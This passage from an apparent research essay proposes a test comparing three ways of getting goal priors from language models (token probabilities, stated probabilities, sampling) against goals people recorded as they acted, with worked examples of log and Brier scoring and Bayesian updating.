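The two kinds of data also appear differently in training text. Newspapers publish poll results as percentages, so a model may have read something close to the right distribution. People's reasons for entering a kitchen mostly appear one at a time, in stories and conversations. This could help string scores and samples from a base model, because the model learns directly from such text, but stories also omit many dull goals and overrepresent strange ones. A choice of airport or restaurant is closer to a goal than a poll answer is, but it is made from a fixed list and may depend more on which places are famous than on what the person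 is doing at the time.

A person's goals also change over the day. Someone's view of their government is probably the same at 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., but their reason for entering the kitchen often isn't. A method that captures what groups of people are like could do well on surveys and still account poorly for the time of day.

How well a model's distribution matches people's views depends on the population. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that DeepSeek-R1's stated distributions scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, and that writing the prompt in the country's language usually improved the match. A goal prior for a home in Cairo may therefore be worse than one for a home in Chicago, whichever method produces it.

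### A test on recorded goals

None of these studies compares the three methods on goals that people recorded as they acted. Existing records of daily life would only partly fill this gap. A time-use diary shows what people did at each hour, but an entry such as "preparing food" doesn't show why someone walked into the kitchen. Sensors can record which cupboard a person opened, but researchers who inferred the goal from that would be testing the prior against the behaviour it is supposed to help explain.

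Asking people directly would be better. Participants could answer a phone prompt, as they enter a room, about what they mainly came in to do. Researchers would sort the answers into goals by hand, without seeing any model's output, and keep the data private so that no model could have trained on it. The list of candidate goals would come from a separate group of participants and include a catch-all category. Every method would then distribute its probability over the same goals.

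Each method should be used in its best form: token probabilities with summed paraphrases or rotated letters, stated probabilities with the question about 100 people, and sampling frequencies with at least 100 answers, grouped by meaning.

Sampling's measured accuracy depends on the number of samples and the temperature. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a comparison that draws five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. With five answers, the frequencies can only be multiples of 0.2, and the low temperature further concentrates them on the most likely answers, so sampling would look worse than it is.

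Each method should also get a temperature fitted on separate situations, since fitting a temperature alone halved GPT-4's error in the opinion survey. The baselines would be equal probabilities for all goals and the goal frequencies for each hour in the fitting data.

The models should include a base model and the assistants its developers built from it, so that any difference between them comes from the later training. If string scores and samples do best in the base model and worst in the assistant, that would suggest the survey results mostly reflect fine-tuning. If stated probabilities from a large assistant beat everything taken from base models, the survey results would extend to goals. The test needs several model families because results on air travel varied so much across sizes of Llama.

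### Scoring the priors

Total variation distance requires knowing the human distribution in each situation, and few situations will have enough participants for that. The log score and the Brier score avoid the problem, because they work with one person per situation. If a prior gives probability p(g) to each goal and the person's actual goal is h, then

log score = −ln p(h)

Brier score = Σ (p(g) − o(g))²

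where o(g) is 1 for the actual goal and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules.

They can still disagree about which of two imperfect priors is better. In this example, prior A is roughly right about every goal, as rounded stated probabilities might be. Prior B is exactly right about the two common goals but gives candles almost no probability, as can happen when sampling misses a rare goal, which is then assigned a tiny minimum probability.

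| Goal | True share | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Take medication | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Feed the cat | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.0999 |
| Look for candles | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Average Brier score | 0.543 | 0.559 | 0.544 |
| Average log score | 0.948 | 0.989 | 1.036 |

B has the better Brier score, almost as good as that of the true shares, but A has the better log score. When someone wants candles, B's log score for that person is 9.2, compared with 3.0 for A. The Brier score is almost the same for a probability of 0.0001 as for one of 0.02, because the squared difference is tiny.

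The log score is the better guide to how a goal prior treats rare goals. With the likelihoods used earlier for opening the candle drawer, the posterior for candles should be 0.94, but prior A gives 0.98 and prior B gives 0.07. A log score is infinite if the actual goal had a prior of zero, so all the methods need the same small minimum probability. Otherwise, the result will mostly depend on how each method treats zeros.

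The log score also needs more people, because it depends mostly on a few rare goals. For these two priors, the average difference would reach twice its standard error with about 230 people under the Brier score and about 1,400 under the log score. Reporting both scores would show whether a method's errors are in the common goals or the rare ones.

The hourly baseline should come from as many participants as possible. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes a similar approach, testing models on about 100 respondents per question but estimating the human distributions from the full survey.

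### After the person acts

Finally, researchers would measure how much the choice of method matters in practice. They would record what each participant did after entering the room, update each prior by Bayes' rule using the same likelihoods, and compute the log score of each posterior after one, three and ten actions.

The difference should shrink as we observe more actions. Suppose coffee and medication are the only possible goals, and fine-tuning has sharpened the prior for coffee from the right value, 0.60, to 0.84. Suppose also that the actions are independent given the goal, and that each is 3.5 times as probable for medication as for coffee, as reaching for a glass was.

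| Actions observed | Posterior for coffee, right prior | Posterior for coffee, sharpened prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The sharpened prior is about one action behind. In general, the number of extra actions needed to make up for a wrong prior is

ln(right prior odds / wrong prior odds) / ln(likelihood ratio of each action)

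Here the prior odds of medication are wrong by a factor of about 3.4, so the delay is ln 3.4 / ln 3.5, or roughly one action. Prior B's odds for candles are wrong by a factor of about 200, and correcting them would take four extra actions of the same strength.
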